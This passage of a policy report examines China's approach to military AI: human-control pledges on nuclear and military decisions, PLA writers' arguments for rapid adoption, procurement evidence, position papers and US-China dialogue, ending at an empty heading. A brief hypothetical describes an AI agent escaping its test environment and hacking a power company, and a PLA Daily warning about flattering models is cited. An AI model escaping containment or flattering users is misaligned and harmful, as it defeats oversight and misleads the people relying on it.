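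A month later, the members of the convention gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they did not decide whether it would be legally binding. China could use those talks to turn its definition into law, or to limit any ban to the weapons its definition covers.

### Nuclear weapons and the promise of human involvement

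China has made a more specific statement about nuclear weapons. When Xi and Biden met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that the two countries had never made this statement before. Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary of the meeting echoed the point.

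The statement is best understood as a political commitment. It appears in a readout, which is a government's own summary of a meeting, and the readout sets up no inspections, penalties or procedure for complaints. Either government could abandon the commitment without breaking a treaty, though it would have to explain why it had reversed a position it had affirmed in public.

Sullivan said that neither country had been about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons, and called human control "a good place to start", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). The agreement was probably easy to reach because neither side had to change what it was doing. It covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. For other military uses of AI, the readout calls only for development in a "prudent and responsible manner", a phrase Chinese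 diplomats had used in their 2022 working paper.

Xi and Donald Trump may have gone further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions made by "SI" ("super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). He also said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

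Bessent's two descriptions differ in scope. A rule that humans must be involved in every military decision covers the drone that attacks vehicles by itself, but a rule limited to major actions probably does not cover a single drone strike. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", because an officer who launches the drone in the morning is involved in what it does that afternoon even if the officer cannot control it by then.

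There is less evidence for this agreement than for the nuclear statement. It does not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for cooperation to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but he did not mention weapons or military decisions in that remark. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by late November neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

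Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that the two countries need to set clear limits on which decisions humans must make. Without them, he warned, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. A useful agreement would therefore have to specify which decisions it covers, such as choosing each target or starting an operation, and how much time and information a person must have before making them.

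## How military writers weigh faster adoption against risk

Chinese military authors also cite human control to justify adopting AI quickly. They argue that if a commander keeps the final decision, the PLA can start using AI and fix its faults along the way. Kong Rui, Chen Xiaoqian and Sun Penghao took roughly this position in *PLA Daily* on 19 August 2026, urging the PLA to build military AI agents faster while warning that an agent becomes less predictable as it gains autonomy.

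Authors rarely set out the whole argument in one place, but their articles share these steps:

1. AI is changing how wars are won.
2. Armies that adapt late lose.
3. People can correct AI's known faults while they develop and use it.
4. The PLA should therefore adopt AI quickly, under human supervision.

The conclusion depends on all three premises. If AI only improved existing ways of fighting, a few years' delay would do little harm. Fast adoption would leave the armed forces with a lot of unreliable equipment if engineers could not correct the technology's faults.

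### Calls for faster adoption in 2026

At a Politburo study session on 30 July, Xi made the year's most authoritative call for wider military use of unmanned intelligent technology. He told the armed forces to "gradually build an intelligent military system", according to the translation in TASS's *China to step up unmanned technologies use in army* (2026). "Gradually" applies to the system as a whole, so it isn't an instruction to slow any single program.

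Xinhua's Chinese summary of the session mentions no hazard specific to AI. Xi called for closer supervision of major projects, more action against corruption and testing under realistic combat conditions. He presented the tests as a way to build fighting strength and did not make them a condition for using AI, though they could expose an unreliable drone. Less than two weeks earlier, he had stressed at an international conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control.

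*Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* (Liu, 2026) reports that *PLA Daily* described the US-Israeli campaign against Iran as the first to use AI throughout the cycle of operations, from analyzing intelligence to identifying targets, planning and assessment. The newspaper called this a "turning point" and said a rapid move of AI into combat use was "inevitable". Most of its priorities for the PLA concerned battlefield awareness, including early-warning software that tracks targets and predicts an enemy's intentions.

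The Defense Ministry drew a different lesson from American conduct than *PLA Daily* did. In March 2026, the ministry's Jiang Bin warned about algorithms with power over life and death. His warning doesn't contradict *PLA Daily*'s call to catch up, since a country can object to how a rival uses a weapon and still want the weapon. But Jiang was criticizing the United States in front of the foreign press, while *PLA Daily* was addressing Chinese troops.

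InternetUA's *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, summarizes two August articles in the defense journal *China Military Science* that argue for using AI in command. According to the report, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wanted the PLA to collect huge amounts of combat data, use algorithms to produce the best plans and use AI to automate decisions in real time. Scholars from his university and the National University of Defense Technology proposed a more modest role for algorithms, helping commanders process information and develop their plans.

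Several writers present the change as unavoidable. The Washington Times (2026) quotes Chai Shan, a Chinese military author, as saying that air warfare will "ultimately and inevitably" become intelligentized. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force think tank, translated his text and described it as having "the imprimatur of orthodoxy". *PLA Daily*'s essay of 24 October 2026 opens with a quotation from Engels to make a similar point, but Engels did not claim that the first army to use a new technology wins.

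These writers call AI adoption inevitable, yet they also urge the PLA to pursue it. They evidently mean that other armed forces will adopt AI whatever China does, so the PLA can choose only whether to adopt it early or late.

### What the PLA wants AI to do

Takagi counted 132 *PLA Daily* theory articles on military AI from 2023. Of these, 91 fell into four areas, which gives some idea of where writers expected AI to help.

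| Area | Articles | What writers expected from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Military decision-making | 40 | Predict how a plan will turn out, suggest changes, draft new plans |
| Unmanned weapons | 27 | Operate for long periods in deep water or at high altitude, attack in groups |
| Cognitive domain operations | 14 | Analyze public opinion and tailor messages to it |
| Situational awareness | 10 | Sort more satellite and sensor data than people can read |

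If he put each article in only one area, the table leaves out 41 of them. Some of these dealt with training, logistics or weapons development. Forecasting demand for spare parts is a fairly safe first use of AI, because a wrong forecast wastes supplies but seldom causes deaths.

Decision-making was the most common subject and the hardest to reconcile with human control. Takagi describes a forecast with three phases. At first, a language model trained on ancient wars answers a commander's questions about similar cases. Later it drafts reconnaissance plans, fire plans and whole operational plans from the commander's guidance. In the last phase, AI handles the entire process from planning to combat and dominates decisions on the battlefield. It is unclear what the commander, who makes every decision in the first phase, would still decide by then.

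More recent writing concentrates on kill chains. In a RAND report, Wang and colleagues describe AI integration as essential to the PLA's goals, the most ambitious of which is to match or exceed the US military by mid-century. They find that the PLA is focusing on building AI into the separate parts of kill chains and on combining information from different domains, such as air and sea. Better integration would let a satellite's sighting of a ship reach a missile unit without passing through several offices.

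CNA (2026), an American defense research organization, finds that Chinese analysts use American kill chains as a benchmark. They follow programs such as Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's effort to connect sensors and weapons across the services. When they describe what China needs, they often imply that it must close its kill chain faster than the United States does.

Suppose a unit needs four minutes to find a missile launcher, five to identify it, three to get human approval for an attack and three to strike. The whole process takes 15 minutes, but the launcher drives away after 12, so the strike misses it. If software cuts identification to one minute, the process takes 11 minutes and the strike succeeds. Human approval now takes 27 percent of the total time instead of 20 percent, which makes it a more tempting step to shorten. Because the unit's speed is judged against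 a rival who is also getting faster, the unit will always have a reason to save more time.

### Whether AI is changing how wars are won

*PLA Daily* supported this premise in May 2021 with figures on how long a force takes to observe a situation, orient itself, decide on a response and act, known as the OODA cycle. The cycle took about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, drones that could both find and strike targets made it nearly instantaneous.

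These figures show that war has become faster, but they are poor evidence about AI. By the newspaper's numbers, the cycle shrank by a factor of more than 400 between 1991 and 2003, well before modern AI. Networks and precision weapons, which Chinese doctrine classes as informatization, are a more likely cause. A drone with its own camera and missile also shortens the cycle, even when a person flies it by remote control. Speed also did not decide every war on the list. The United States had the 19-minute cycle in Afghanistan and still failed to defeat the Taliban in 20 years.

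The Iran war is better evidence because armed forces reportedly used AI at every stage, but it still doesn't show how much AI contributed to the result. The United States and Israel also had powerful air forces, and no one can test how the campaign would have gone without AI.

Some Chinese scholars make more modest claims about how AI will change war. Jia and Wang (2020), in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, treat current AI as a set of tools for processing data according to definite rules. They expect it to make unmanned weapons cheaper, allow more decentralized networks and speed up the OODA cycle. In their view, this will still be informatized war, but fought by intelligent units. They also think AI leaves nuclear deterrence stable and may help preserve the balance between the great powers. An official who accepted their account would have good reasons to adopt AI but much less reason to hurry.

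The lack of an official definition makes the larger claim hard to test. 東洋経済オンライン's *中国軍が猛進する｢智能化戦争｣と新たに掲げる第3の作戦｢控制戦｣の実態* (2026) gives a representative definition by Li Minghai of China's National Defense University. He describes intelligentized war as integrated war that uses intelligent weapons and matching tactics, is based on networked devices, and is fought on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in the electromagnetic, cyber and cognitive domains. This definition would fit almost any large future war between advanced armed forces.

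Takagi asks whether the PLA overestimates AI. The optimists he read acknowledged its present limits but argued that a large enough model might suddenly acquire new abilities, as ChatGPT seemed to have done, and that it was a mistake to judge AI only by what it could do in 2023. One compared the problems of conventional war to the manure left by London's 300,000 horses in the early 20th century, a problem that cars made irrelevant. The comparison shows that a new technology can remove an old problem, but not that AI will remove the PLA's. Cars also created new problems, including accidents and exhaust fumes.

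Other optimists pointed to AI's high scores on the American bar exam and a biology olympiad, and to AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go by playing against itself. But an exam question contains the information needed to answer it, and Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, while a commander has to deal with missing reports and lies. AlphaZero's practice games were reliable training because they followed the same rules as real games, but a simulated war follows rules its programmers have guessed.

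Takagi concludes that the PLA knows its reforms could be based on an overestimate. He warns that people have put too much faith in a single technology before. In the 1920s, the Italian strategist Giulio Douhet argued that bombers alone could break an enemy's will, yet no country in the Second World War surrendered because of strategic bombing alone. Takagi also acknowledges that the PLA might design a new kind of war and surprise its opponents, as Germany surprised France in 1940.

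His evidence answers only part of his question. Editors published many warnings, so the PLA has not overlooked AI's faults, but it could still expect too much from the technology. Checking for that would mean comparing the predicted benefits with results in exercises or war, and theory articles seldom report such results.

### Whether armies that adapt late lose

In *PLA Daily* on 25 November 2026, Zhang Xicheng compared preparing for intelligentized war to an exam question that the PLA must answer before its competitors do. He wrote that failure to answer "is itself the greatest risk", the only time he used the word "risk". He also argued that an army that is even slightly late will find it very hard to overtake the leaders.

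He gave no example of an army that lost because it adopted a technology late. Takagi's example of 1940 instead supports early thinking and experiments, but not buying large numbers of immature weapons. France had more and better tanks than Germany but used them mainly to support infantry. Germany won with a better theory, which it had begun to develop in the 1920s, when tanks were still primitive.

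Late adopters also have advantages, because they can copy designs that work and avoid ones that failed. Chinese military researchers, for example, have adapted American language models. If starting late made it impossible to compete, China would already have had little hope against the United States. Zhang could reply that a new technology gives weaker countries a brief chance to pass stronger ones, and that this chance is closing. He may be right, but he would need to explain when it closes and why.

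A contributor to the theory pages of *PLA Daily* had described the same competitive pressure as a danger on 7 May 2020. The contributor wrote that AI was still too weak to guarantee robust and predictable systems, but that armed forces would take the risk anyway because no great power dared to fall behind its rival. The article called this a "prisoner's dilemma", a standard example in game theory in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

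In the table, each country can either test its systems fully or rush them into service. The first number in each cell is country A's result, the second is country B's, and higher numbers are better.

| | B tests fully | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B tests fully, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by testing. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and 1 by testing. A therefore rushes whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Each gets 2, though each would have got 3 if both had tested.

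The example assumes that an untested system gives its owner an advantage. If the system fails so often that a country rushing alone gets 2 instead of 4, A should test if it expects B to test, and rush only if it expects B to rush. CSET's finding that Chinese experts tended to overestimate American military AI is relevant here because they may think the race is faster than it is.

Zhang and the 2020 contributor agree that great powers fear falling behind. Zhang treats this fear as a reason to speed up, while the 2020 contributor sees it as the cause of a bad outcome. The 2020 contributor also raises the risks of unreliable systems, poisoned data and machines that leave so little time for decisions that striking first becomes tempting. China might still rush under either view, but only the 2020 contributor's view gives it a reason to want an agreement with its rivals.

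The two articles don't prove that the newspaper became less cautious between 2020 and 2026. On 12 November 2026, less than two weeks before Zhang's commentary, Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng warned in *PLA Daily* that highly autonomous offensive weapons could make conflicts easier to start and harder to keep stable. They also named competition, along with technical progress and military need, as one of the three forces behind intelligentization, so the same writers can treat the race as both a motive and a hazard.

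### Whether a risk is ever a reason to wait

Most military authors favor fixing faults while adoption continues. In their August article, Kong, Chen and Sun name three dangers: loss of control, blurred moral responsibility and dependence on machines. They write that ignoring these dangers is unacceptable, but that giving up eating for fear of choking, a Chinese idiom for excessive caution, is even worse. They propose that engineers build in safety valves and emergency mechanisms throughout development. They also call for a code of ethics, a clear division of responsibility, and continued training of people in military skills.

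The military writers warn that relying heavily on one technical approach could lock the PLA into it and hold back other ways of fighting. This warning supports waiting, because the danger is greatest for an army that buys early and in large numbers, before it knows which approach works best. The writers recommend against excessive dependence but don't suggest buying later.

Fixing one weakness can also worsen another. In April 2023, *PLA Daily* admitted that unmanned platforms had low intelligence and little autonomy, and were not yet suited to fast, hard-fought battles. It wanted them to hold formation, avoid threats and carry out orders with less help from the crews of manned vehicles. But by Kong, Chen and Sun's reasoning, the extra autonomy would make the platforms less predictable.

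Sheng, Liang and Song come closest to making risk a reason for delay. They propose standards for a system's stability and want test results to be a precondition for its use. They also want humans to review the decision process at certain points and to take over judgment whenever the system's confidence is low. If the PLA enforced the testing requirement, adoption of a system that failed would be delayed. But the article sets no passing score and names no body with the power to refuse a system that a commander wants. The switch to human judgment would also miss cases where the system is confident but wrong.

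Outside *PLA Daily*, the clearest objection to using AI at all for a particular purpose is the warning in Bresnick's sample against opaque algorithms in nuclear command or early warning. For conventional systems, writers in the sample usually asked for better data and stronger tests.

Delaying a system for more testing is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that the testing would find and prevent a serious failure, *L* is the loss from that failure, and *C* is the harm from fielding the system later. For logistics software, *L* is small and the PLA can reasonably correct mistakes in use. For a system that warns of nuclear attack, *L* is so large that even a very small *p* could justify a long delay. Zhang's commentary covers only *C*, while the two articles on risk discuss the dangers without estimating *p*, *L* or *C*.

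Human supervision is supposed to deal with whatever faults remain, but some writers expect it to weaken as adoption proceeds. Kong, Chen and Sun want to keep a human in the loop, while Sheng, Liang and Song expect humans to move from in the loop to on the loop, and perhaps eventually out of it. They would authorize many "micro decision centers" to act on rules that people have written in advance. People would still be the final judges, but they would exercise much of their control before the battle, when nobody knows exactly what the machines will encounter. Lim counted affirmations of the commander's authority, but these don't show how much of that authority a commander will use during a fight.

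Military writers sometimes ask for tests before use and occasionally oppose AI in nuclear systems, but they seldom argue in print that the PLA should forgo a conventional system because it is too dangerous. Published articles may make the PLA look less cautious than it is, however. An officer who postponed a weapon after a failed test would have little reason to announce it, and secrecy rules might forbid him to.

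### Generative AI from the newspaper to the intelligence office

Research on generative AI also combines warnings with development. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study of Chinese military intelligence by the security company Recorded Future, lists *PLA Daily* articles on ChatGPT, starting with one from 21 March 2023. In it, Hu Xiaofeng, who later co-wrote the newspaper's article on AGI, thought that ChatGPT could help with data analysis and support commanders' decisions. Three weeks later, Mao Weihao suggested that it could help analysts search the internet in peacetime and combine battlefield reports into one picture in wartime.

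In November 2023, a group at the Academy of Military Science suggested that generative AI could produce alternative scenarios and check analysts' conclusions for bias. The group also listed problems, namely false documents from foreign rivals, a shortage of suitable training text and the use of state secrets to train a model, but still discussed how to take advantage of the technology. In June 2026, *PLA Daily* warned that models that flatter their users reinforce bias instead of catching it.

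In June 2024, researchers from the Academy of Military Science and two civilian universities described ChatBIT, a prototype they built by adapting Meta's Llama 13B model to work with open-source intelligence, or information from public sources such as news sites and social media. They claimed it could support intelligence analysis, strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions. They also wrote that existing language models had serious problems with hallucination and were unsuitable for direct use in this work, which they treated as a reason to build a specialized model rather than to abandon the task.

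In December 2024, a state-owned defense research institute applied for a patent on a way to train a military model with five kinds of intelligence: open sources, human informants, intercepted signals, geographic data and technical information. The institute said this would help at every stage of intelligence work. The application doesn't show that the method works or that a military unit has used it.

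Haver thinks it very likely that the PLA quickly adopted DeepSeek's models in early 2025, and likely that it uses them for intelligence. Her evidence for the intelligence use is a defense contractor's claim to have supplied the PLA with a DeepSeek-based model. She notes that contractors have a motive to exaggerate, and she did not test their technical claims. She also warns that models built to follow Communist Party ideology could make intelligence analysis less objective. Such a model could pass every technical test and still give commanders politically acceptable answers.

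### Prototypes, purchases and fielded systems

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, covering command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* (2026), the same researchers drew on three years of requests for a *Foreign Affairs* article and found that the PLA was testing AI for unmanned combat vehicles, cyber defense and ship tracking, and for finding targets on land, at sea and in space.

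A contract is stronger evidence than a request, because the buyer may cancel a request or find no suitable supplier. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* counted 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from the same two years. They went to 1,560 organizations, of which 1,222 won only one contract. If each notice named a single winner, the other 338 won nearly five each on average. State-owned companies and research institutions with old ties to the PLA were the leading suppliers. The large number of one-time suppliers suggests that the PLA was trying many ideas, though some of the contracts may have been for ordinary equipment or data services.

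CSET's summary of the *Wish List* study also points to prototypes and short deadlines. This approach somewhat supports the premise that the PLA can correct faults during adoption, since a cheap prototype can fail early without doing much harm. But it works only if officers report failures honestly and drop designs that don't improve. The summary recommends further monitoring for early signs of operational deployment, which suggests that procurement documents alone don't show what units are using.

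The evidence from 2026 is mostly about computing power. At least seven university laboratories that support the Chinese military had sought advanced chips from the American company Nvidia, according to InternetUA. In April, McFaul and Bresnick used PLA procurement documents to argue for tighter limits on such chips in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. Demand for chips shows that the laboratories want to train or run larger models, but not which weapons, if any, will use those models.

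On the day Xinhua reported Xi's July call, state television broadcast a documentary showing four-legged robots, or "mechanical wolves", carrying rockets in an amphibious landing exercise with drones, unmanned boats and troops, according to 世界新聞網's *建軍99年 習近平推進AI智能軍事體系 加強無人技術作戰應用* (2026). The film shows that the robots exist and could perform for the cameras, but it is weak evidence of how many the PLA has, how much people controlled them or how they would cope with jamming.

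| Evidence | What it establishes | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT | Researchers adapted a model for military use | Whether any unit adopted it |
| Patent applications | Someone designed a method | Whether it works |
| Procurement requests | The PLA wanted a product | Whether it bought one |
| Contract awards | The PLA chose a supplier | Whether the product arrived and works |
| Televised exercise | The equipment could perform in that setting | Numbers, reliability and degree of autonomy |

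Complaints in *PLA Daily* are some of the better public evidence that new equipment has reached the troops. In May 2026, *PLA Daily* criticized units that kept unmanned and intelligent equipment in storage. In November, Zhang wrote that some units had received new equipment but still planned operations by old habits. He warned that without connected data and trained people, even advanced devices would be scattered "technological ornaments", and that weapons that stayed in laboratories or exhibitions would not become fighting strength. He wanted units to use the equipment in realistic exercises against an opponent. Such exercises could also reveal faults that should keep a system out of service, but Zhang mentioned the exercises only as a way to turn technology into combat power.

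## What China asks of other states on military AI

Chinese diplomats ask rival countries to show restraint in military AI, while PLA writers urge China's armed forces to adopt it before those rivals do. The diplomats' central request is that no country use AI to seek "absolute military advantage" (绝对军事优势). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs uses the phrase without defining it in both its *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) and the paper it submitted to the UN in 2025.

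### Absolute advantage and legitimate defense

The word "absolute" must allow some kinds of advantage, or no army could improve its equipment. It most plausibly means a lead so large that other countries can no longer defend themselves or retaliate. The 2021 text mentions absolute advantage alongside escalation and damage to "global strategic balance and stability", and the 2025 text mentions it alongside harm to other countries' security interests. A country would have such a lead if AI let it find and destroy nearly all of an enemy's missile launchers, but not if AI only kept its drones in the air for longer.

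Both papers allow countries to strengthen their "legitimate defense capabilities", and the 2021 paper assumes they will develop advanced weapons. The English text of the 2025 paper also uses "legitimate" for other countries' security interests, which a country must not harm. The Chinese original uses 正当 (rightful) for a country's own defense and 合理 (reasonable) for other countries' interests. A government could therefore admit that another country has a security interest and still dismiss it as unreasonable.

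Advantage and defense are hard to separate in practice, because a force meant for defense can also be stronger than its rivals. Software that tracks every ship in the Taiwan Strait, for example, could serve either purpose. Beijing, which claims Taiwan as its territory, would call the software defensive, while people in Taiwan would see preparations for an invasion. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, in which what one state does to feel safer makes another less safe.

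Almost any country's program, including China's, would pass a test of purpose by its own government's account. The size of the lead a country seeks is a more objective test. RAND's researchers found that the PLA hopes to match or exceed the US military by mid-century. *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), from the American think tank CNAS, describes the aim of intelligentization as an edge over the United States. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the PLA wants an advantage from making decisions faster than its adversaries. None of these aims amounts to an absolute advantage over a country with a large nuclear arsenal.

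But the same test would also clear the United States. In September 2026 Trump put the American lead in AI at one to two years, and a lead of that size doesn't by itself leave China defenseless. So the rule would permit both countries' programs or restrain both, depending on how strict it is. It would restrain only the United States if it judged programs by their purpose and China decided what that purpose was.

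China comes closer to an absolute advantage over its weaker neighbors. If AI helped the PLA find all of Taiwan's mobile missile launchers, the island could lose its ability to hit back. The position papers don't specify whose forces a country should compare its own with, and Beijing would deny that a rule between states applies to Taiwan.

### The 2021 position paper

In 2021, Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, submitted a position paper on regulating military AI to a review conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It was China's first on the subject and the first of its kind under the convention, according to *Proposal made to limit military use of AI tech* (Zhao, 2021).

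A paper like this can contain commitments, appeals and exhortations. In a commitment, China says what it will or won't do. In an appeal, it asks states for something that outsiders could check, at least in principle. In an exhortation, it asks for good conduct without giving any way to tell whether a state has complied.

| Heading in the 2021 paper | What China asks | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
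| Strategic security | Be prudent and responsible; do not seek absolute advantage; prevent miscalculation and escalation | Exhortation |
| Military policies | Never use AI to start a war or pursue hegemony | Exhortation |
| Law and ethics | Obey the laws of war; reduce collateral casualties; observe national or regional ethical norms | Existing legal duty, plus exhortation |
| Technological security | Keep weapons under human control and able to be suspended at any time; restrict the military use of AI data | Appeal |
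| Research and development | Show self-restraint; hold humans responsible; train operators | Exhortation on restraint, appeal on the rest |
| Risk management | Regulate by level of risk; avoid premature use of technologies that may have serious consequences | Appeal on regulation, exhortation on timing |
| Rule-making | Hold talks and work toward a universal international regime | Appeal |
| International cooperation | Developed countries should help developing ones; remove barriers to technology | Appeal |

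The paper's eight headings contain no commitment by China to stop a program, publish a rule or admit an inspector. China is one of the "countries" the paper addresses, however, so other governments can quote the paper back to China.

The paper's request to avoid premature use is the closest it comes to giving a reason to wait. This fits poorly with the advice to troops in *PLA Daily* articles to use new equipment boldly and correct its faults along the way. The paper includes no test for when use is premature, so an officer could reconcile the two by arguing that a given system is ready.

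China's request on ethical norms is also loose, since each country would follow its own norms. Under the last heading, China, which counts itself among the developing countries, asks more of others than of itself. Under the same heading, it also opposes "overstretching the notion of national security", a complaint about foreign technology controls that Xi repeated in July 2026.

### The 2023 initiative and the 2025 submission

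The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), also published by the Foreign Ministry, contains eleven principles, and only one sentence in them deals with armed forces. It urges all countries, "especially major countries", to adopt a prudent and responsible attitude to military AI. The sentence comes under the principle of developing AI for good, which also calls for stopping terrorists and criminals from misusing the technology. The initiative does not use the phrase "absolute military advantage".

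The other ten principles concern AI in general:

- **People and ethics.** Four principles call for AI that increases human well-being, protection of personal data, fair treatment of different groups, and ethical review. These are mostly exhortations, though outsiders could check whether a country had passed a privacy law.
- **Sovereignty and access.** Two principles oppose using AI to interfere in other countries' affairs and defend every country's equal right to develop it. China adds here that it opposes exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains.
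- **Testing and control.** Two principles appeal for tests graded by risk and for technical tools to prevent AI risks. The drafters ask research and development organizations, rather than armies, to keep AI under human control.
- **International rules.** Two principles support wide participation and a greater voice for developing countries. China also backs discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern AI.

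China sent the initiative to the UN Secretary-General on 23 October 2023 and had it circulated to the General Assembly, but circulation did not make it binding.

China returned to military AI in its 2025 submission, which set out five principles. Under the first, "prudent and responsible", it still only urges states not to seek absolute advantage. The second, a "people-centered approach", calls for human control and responsibility. The third, "AI for Good", mostly repeats the duty to obey the laws of war. The fourth, "agile governance", calls for risk assessment and training, provided they do not hinder innovation. The fifth, "multilateralism", calls for support for the UN.

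The submission then makes three proposals. China wants equal attention to security and development, a formula from its civilian policy. It also calls for tests based on levels of risk and for domestic laws suited to each country's "national conditions", and encourages further dialogue and help with governance. In the first proposal, China says it is willing to discuss its people-centered concept with other countries, which is the closest the submission comes to a commitment.

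The 2025 text omits several of the more demanding requests in the 2021 paper: that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time, that countries restrain their research, and that they avoid premature use. The 2025 text is shorter and refers approvingly to the 2021 paper, so China has not withdrawn these requests. But a diplomat who wanted to hold China to the stricter wording would have to quote the 2021 paper.

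### The Defense Ministry's statement of March 2026

On 11 March 2026, Defense Ministry spokesperson Jiang Bin applied these ideas to American conduct in Venezuela and Iran. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times claimed that US forces used AI extensively in both campaigns, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT World.

In the bilingual text carried by Tencent News, Jiang objects to four practices:

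- unrestricted military use of AI
- the use of AI to violate other countries' sovereignty
- letting AI "excessively affect war decisions"
- giving algorithms power over life and death

He did not identify any strike in Venezuela or Iran in which an algorithm had chosen whom to kill, and he did not ask the United States to adopt any specific safeguard.

Jiang's standard for war decisions would also be hard to apply to the PLA, whose newspaper has printed a forecast that AI will dominate such decisions. He did not explain how much influence would be "excessive". The standard might allow an officer to ask software to compare three plans, but not to approve whatever it recommends.

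Jiang's wording was also sharper than that of the position papers. In Chinese he opposed "absolute military hegemony" (绝对军事霸权), which became "absolute military dominance" in the English version. The 2025 submission uses "advantage" in the same place. Unlike an advantage, which analysts can measure at least roughly, hegemony is an accusation about motives. Chinese officials accuse the United States of it and say China will never seek it, so they can oppose hegemony without accepting any limit on the PLA.

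### What China has endorsed, declined and voted on

Outside the UN, the main forum for these questions is a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). All three produced non-binding documents.

| Occasion | Outcome | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM summit, The Hague, 2023 | A "call to action" | Endorsed it |
| REAIM summit, Seoul, 2024 | A "blueprint for action" | Declined |
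| UN General Assembly resolution 79/239, 2024 | A request for states' views on military AI | Submitted its 2025 paper |
| REAIM summit, A Coruña, February 2026 | 20 principles, endorsed by 35 of 85 countries | Declined, as did the United States |
| UN General Assembly, October 2026 | 163 votes for negotiations on autonomous weapons | Abstained; the United States voted against |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, November 2026 | Two years of expert talks on an instrument | Did not block them |

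Accounts differ on whether China supported the 2023 call to action at The Hague. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, states that China stayed out of both the 2023 and the 2024 documents. This is probably a mistake, because the report treats the two as a single "blueprint for action", while the Dutch hosts listed China among the supporters of their separate call to action. If so, China's refusals began at Seoul in 2024.

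The content of the principles does not easily explain China's refusal at A Coruña. The Straits Times reports that they affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and call for risk assessment, testing and training. China had asked for much the same in its own papers. The main addition was a call for states to share information on how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security".

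China may have objected to sharing such information, or to a forum outside the UN. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defense minister, compared the governments' choice to a prisoner's dilemma, as a *PLA Daily* contributor had in 2020.

At the UN, China has neither led nor openly opposed efforts to regulate autonomous weapons. Its definition of an unacceptable weapon is so narrow that a treaty based on it would affect few real systems. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works by consensus, so any member could have stopped the new round of talks in November. China risked little by letting the talks go ahead, because it can also block the result.

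### The dialogue with the United States

China and the United States held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, and began a new dialogue in September 2026 during trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the new exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. Taiwan's United Daily News reports that Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led them and agreed to set up a channel for major AI incidents.

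The US and Chinese governments announced the AI safety channel on 26 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, and said they would hold another round of talks in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. On 28 September, Xinhua quoted Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry as saying that China was ready to continue the dialogue but wanted the UN to have the central role in AI governance.

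If an AI agent run by a Chinese company escaped its test environment and broke into an American power company, officials in Washington might think the Chinese government had ordered the attack. Beijing could use an incident channel to quickly correct this dangerous misunderstanding, provided Chinese officials knew what had happened and American officials believed them.

The channel was not yet operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which cites Reuters. Senior officials were still relying mostly on direct contact with one another. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent described larger plans for exchanges on testing advanced models before release and on preserving human control.

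The leaders also pledged greater cooperation on AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, though The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Bessent announced the understanding on military decisions the next day, but Udinmwen notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two sides scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November.

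By then the dialogue had produced one round of talks and an agreement to build a channel. Two economic officials lead the dialogue, so it is better suited to handling accidents involving civilian AI than a collision between military drones. The planned memorandum on crisis communications might cover such a collision.

### Risk reduction or a restraint on a stronger rival

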